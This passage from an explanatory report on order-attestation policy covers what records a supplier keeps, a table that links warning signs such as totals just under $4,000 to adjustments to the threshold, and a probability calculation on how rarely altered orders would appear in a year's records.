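Besides the evidence for each attested order, the supplier should record the running total, the version of the rule and the reason for each decision. It should also keep its estimates of *p*, *r*, *L* and *c*, with the date and the name of whoever made them. Wu and colleagues require that rerunning a decision with the same inputs gives the same answer. The supplier can use this to test a new threshold on last year's orders before adopting it.

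| What the records show | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Many totals stop just short of $4,000 | Someone is avoiding the check | Check more small orders at random and phone the buyers |
| Altered software causes losses below the limit | The estimate of *p* is too low | Lower the threshold |
| Nearly every refusal turns out to be honest | The estimate of *c* is too low | Update the reference values, then raise the threshold if that doesn't help |
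| Employees grant exceptions every week | The rule blocks ordinary business | Find the commonest cause and change the rule |
| Other checks also stop everything that attestation stops | The estimate of *r* is too high | Stop requiring attestation for that request |
| Small buyers fail far more often than large ones | Small buyers can't meet the requirement | Offer them an alternative |

NIST recommends tracking similar figures for identity checks, including failure rates, confirmed fraud, help-desk calls, complaints and the time taken to resolve them. The supplier should also count orders that buyers abandon after a demand for attestation, because honest buyers that give up are not recorded as refusals and are harder to spot.

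A yearly review seems about right, with an extra one whenever a chip maker announces a serious flaw or the supplier adds a new type of request. A record with no attacks will be the hardest case. If 1 in 100,000 orders is altered, the supplier's 1,825 large orders a year would include an altered one about every 55 years, so it should expect an empty record. But attestation pays for itself only if about four orders a year are altered. If that many were altered and attestation caught half of them, it would catch none in about one year in seven, and none two years in a row about one time in 55. After two such years, the supplier should seriously consider dropping attestation for orders and relying on named approvals, although it can't rule out that the check deterred thieves.
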